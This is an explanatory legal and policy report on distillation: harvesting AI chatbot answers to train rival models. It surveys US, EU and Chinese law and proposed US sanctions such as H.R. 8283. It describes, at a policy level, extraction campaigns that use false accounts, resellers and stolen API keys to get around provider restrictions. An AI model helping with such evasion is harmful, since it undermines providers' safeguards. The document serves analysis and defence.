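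Copyright law can even help the harvester, because it overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Bright Data had sold posts that it scraped from X, the social network. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence, which gives it no right to stop others from copying them. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's contract claim over the copying and sale of posts because X was trying to create a private copyright system.

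A provider that sues over copied answers is also trying to control text it doesn't own. On Alsup's reasoning, a ban on copying answers with a program looks vulnerable. A ban on training a competing model is easier to defend because it restricts what the customer builds. The provider could also cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a federal appeals court outside Alsup's circuit enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a phone directory on CD-ROM, even though copyright did not protect the listings. Because courts disagree, the result may depend on where the provider sues.

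Unfair-competition claims can fail for the same reason. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a New York case about Reddit posts that appear in Google's search results. Reddit accused SerpApi, which scrapes those results, and its customer Perplexity of unfair competition and unjust enrichment. The court dismissed both claims because they were really about unauthorised copying.

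### Do false accounts make it hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money. The officer had a valid login, so the court held that using it for a forbidden purpose did not break this law. The court described access as a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

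In April 2022, a federal appeals court applied this idea to hiQ. It found that the law probably did not cover scraping of public LinkedIn profiles, because anyone can open those pages. That finding was about hacking, so it did not prevent hiQ from losing the argument over contract seven months later.

A customer who logs in to Claude normally and trains a rival on the answers resembles the police officer, since the access was valid and only the purpose was forbidden. The provider's case is stronger if the customer uses false accounts, particularly after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company accessed Facebook without authorisation when it carried on after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network address. A provider that closes a lab's accounts and tells it in writing to stay away therefore has a stronger case if the lab returns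 under another name. The case is stronger still if the lab uses stolen API keys.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that this law applies more directly than trade-secret law to the campaigns that providers disclosed in February, because the harvesters used false credentials to get around restrictions. The law would fit poorly if the conversations were copied from a forum, because the harvester never accesses the provider's computers.

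### Is it illegal to get past a bot check?

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Google sued SerpApi under the act on 19 December 2025, accusing the company of bypassing its SearchGuard system and selling that ability to others. SearchGuard uses puzzles and browser tests to keep programs away from Google's search results.

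Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, chief judge of the federal court in northern California, dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly alleged that the owners of copyrighted material in its results had authorised SearchGuard. According to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed*, the judge permanently rejected the claims about results that contain no copyrighted material and let Google try again with the rest.

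Google's new complaint, filed on 10 August, added terms from its licensing deals. Search Engine Journal reports that one partner required Google to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect licensed content from outside access. SerpApi replied that Google had identified only two specific works, photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays, and that copyright protected neither (SerpApi's *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time*).

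The judge dismissed the case again on 9 November because Google had not alleged enough facts, but did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi*). Google had until 30 November to amend its complaint again or lose the case for good. If it filed on the last day, SerpApi's reply is due by 21 December.

Reddit has done better against SerpApi under the same law. Loeb & Loeb explain that Reddit's complaint described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, and that Reddit itself owns the copyright in tens of thousands of posts and comments. The New York court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. It rejected the argument that SearchGuard can't control access because people can read the results freely, and compared the system to a front door that recognises residents' faces.

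By that reasoning, a bot check on a chat page could count as an access control. But the check would still have to protect a copyrighted work, and most answers aren't copyrighted. Reasoning traces aren't either, even when encrypted, because no person wrote them. A provider would have a better chance if its chatbot displayed licensed news articles and the licence required it to keep scrapers out.

A robots.txt file offers less protection than a bot check. In December 2025, a judge dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken the DMCA by ignoring such a file. According to Search Engine Journal, Ziff Davis had not plausibly alleged that the file effectively controls access.

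### Can something shown to every customer be secret?

A trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A single answer on a customer's screen doesn't meet that test, but a very large collection of answers might.

In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company let anyone request life-insurance quotes from its database through a website. A hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court held that taking more quotes than any person could have collected by hand might be improper, even though each quote was publicly available.

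A provider could make the same argument about 16 million answers. But Compulife had a secret database, and the hacker had copied a large part of it, while a harvester copies a sample of answers that did not exist until it asked for them. American law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works, and a harvester could argue that distillation is a form of this. The provider would reply that the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so reverse engineering through false accounts should not qualify.

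Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted answers can be trade secrets. Hidden reasoning traces are the best candidate for trade secret protection, since OpenAI and Anthropic work hard to hide them from customers. Hiding the traces could therefore strengthen a later lawsuit even if someone manages to obtain them.

### Europe and China

The European Union gives database makers a separate 15-year right to stop others from extracting a substantial part of a database. To qualify, a maker must invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In a 2004 dispute over horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating the data doesn't count. That is a serious obstacle for providers, which spend most of their money on creating answers. A site that collects and organises shared conversations would have a better claim.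 The right also belongs mainly to European makers, so an American provider may not qualify.

European law makes it easier for providers to restrict scraping by contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice decided that the airline could use its terms to restrict scraping even if no copyright or database right protected its flight data. An EU court might therefore enforce a ban that an American judge who followed Alsup would reject, though national contract law could still limit the ban.

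Chinese courts have treated scraping as unfair competition. In 2017, a Shanghai court ruled on appeal against the search company Baidu, which had copied large numbers of reviews from the restaurant site Dianping into its own services. Baidu's crawler had obeyed Dianping's robots.txt file, but the court held that permission to crawl the reviews didn't entitle Baidu to use them as a substitute for Dianping's service. Baidu had to pay more than 3 million yuan. Since October 2025, China's unfair-competition law has also specifically forbidden businesses to use fraud or bypass technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds.

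In principle, an American provider could use both against a Chinese lab that collected its answers through false accounts, but a Chinese court might not agree. The lab could argue that Anthropic has no Chinese business to protect because it doesn't sell Claude in China.

### What has the US government done?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. In it, the administration promises to share information about campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop defences with them. It also promises to "explore" ways to hold foreign harvesters accountable. The memo imposes no penalty and, Defense One (2026) reports, names no company. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the memo needs specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

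Antitrust law is one obstacle to coordination because it restricts what competitors may tell each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow exchanges, such as sharing details of fraudulent accounts, would probably be legal, but that company lawyers will stay cautious without official guidance. The US antitrust agencies gave similar guidance on cybersecurity in 2014.

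The most ambitious proposal is H.R. 8283, a U.S. House bill titled the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Within 180 days of its passage, the government would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the fraudulent accounts for them. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze offenders' property in the United States.

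In the version introduced in April, extracting a closed model's capabilities counts as an attack if it breaches terms that forbid training another model on its outputs, even if no false account is involved. Officials could infer the purpose of the prompts from their volume, coordination or timing. Training that the provider's terms allow is exempt.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, according to CNAS. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that it would cost $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A milder bipartisan bill announced in October would have NIST, the national standards agency, develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal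 guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

The Commerce Department could add companies to the Entity List without a new law. According to Just Security, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. That standard is much lower than a court's, which matters because so little of the providers' evidence is public. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had listed nobody over distillation as of mid-October.

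Listing a company may not stop it from harvesting. The department added Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the company later harvested GPT-5.5's answers, according to the joint advisory. The list makes it harder to buy American chips but does little to prevent someone from opening an account through a reseller.

A broader restriction on chips may matter more. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences aimed at limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) doesn't list harvesting among the reasons for refusing a licence, but a company needs computing power to train on the answers it collects. The Entity List didn't stop Z.AI from developing models, but an unnamed source told the newspaper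 that providers' safeguards had helped to delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

Harvesting continues anyway. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found in them increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

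### Who else would these rules affect?

A provider that forbids competitors to learn from its answers protects its investment but also shields itself from competition. If every leading provider has the same rule, a new company loses a cheap way to catch up, though it can still use models with public weights or pay human experts. The rule can also be vague. A shop that uses Claude's answers to train a small model for sorting customers' emails may not know whether that model competes with Claude.

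H.R. 8283 would make this problem worse by attaching government penalties to terms that a private company writes and can change. Its definition covers any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack, even one in a friendly country. A French startup that trained on a few thousand of Claude's answers could face sanctions, while a Californian startup that did the same would risk only a lawsuit. The government might never use the power this way, but the French startup's investors would have to consider the risk. CNAS uses a narrower definition, covering only models developed for a foreign adversary or for companies under its control. Congress could also require proof of deception, such as false accounts, which would exclude most ordinary disputes over terms.

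Researchers who audit chat pages may break the same terms as harvesters, because they collect answers automatically and sometimes need several accounts. American courts have given them some protection from prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create false profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and a federal court held that breaking the sites' terms would not violate the hacking law. A provider can still close auditors' accounts or sue them for breach of contract, and a small university team may drop a project rather than risk that.

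EU law may give auditors more rights. The Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to let qualified researchers use data publicly accessible on their sites to study certain risks to society. ChatGPT has been classed as a very large search engine since August. But it is unclear whether an answer that appears only after a researcher enters a prompt counts as publicly accessible. If it doesn't, the Act would let researchers study shared conversations but would not give them a right to run their own tests.

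Sanctions could also affect people who use Chinese models with public weights. Just Security warns that freezing a lab's property would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on its models, even under permissive licences. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to CNAS, and would have to check which ones they could keep offering. The government could reduce the disruption by exempting models that people have already downloaded, but people could then keep using the copied abilities, since nobody can recall the weights.

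### Enforcing a judgment abroad

An American court can order a Chinese lab to pay damages or delete a model, but no treaty obliges a Chinese court to enforce the order. Prosecutors face a similar problem, because the accused can stay in China. A judgment is more useful against a company that has property, customers or investors in countries that would enforce it.

A provider may also struggle to prove its case. CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers of its cloud platform not to share their prompts and answers with the models' developers. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see evidence of a campaign run through Amazon. In a lawsuit, Anthropic could ask a court to order Amazon to produce the records, but it would first need enough evidence to justify the request.

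Companies can also restructure to avoid sanctions. Just Security reports that Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of earlier listings, and that the government had suspended a rule covering such subsidiaries until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. H.R. 8283 would have officials consider companies at least half owned by a listed harvester. A nominally independent reseller would not meet that test, though the bill separately covers foreign suppliers of fraudulent accounts.

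China could also retaliate. American AI companies sell little there, so Just Security expects restrictions on critical mineral exports to be the more serious threat. Because the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths, sanctions meant to protect AI companies could harm manufacturers outside the dispute.

Resellers outside China are easier to reach, at least where local authorities cooperate. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about harvesting by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A government that shut down a large reseller would cut off many accounts at once, but the labs could switch to a reseller in another country.
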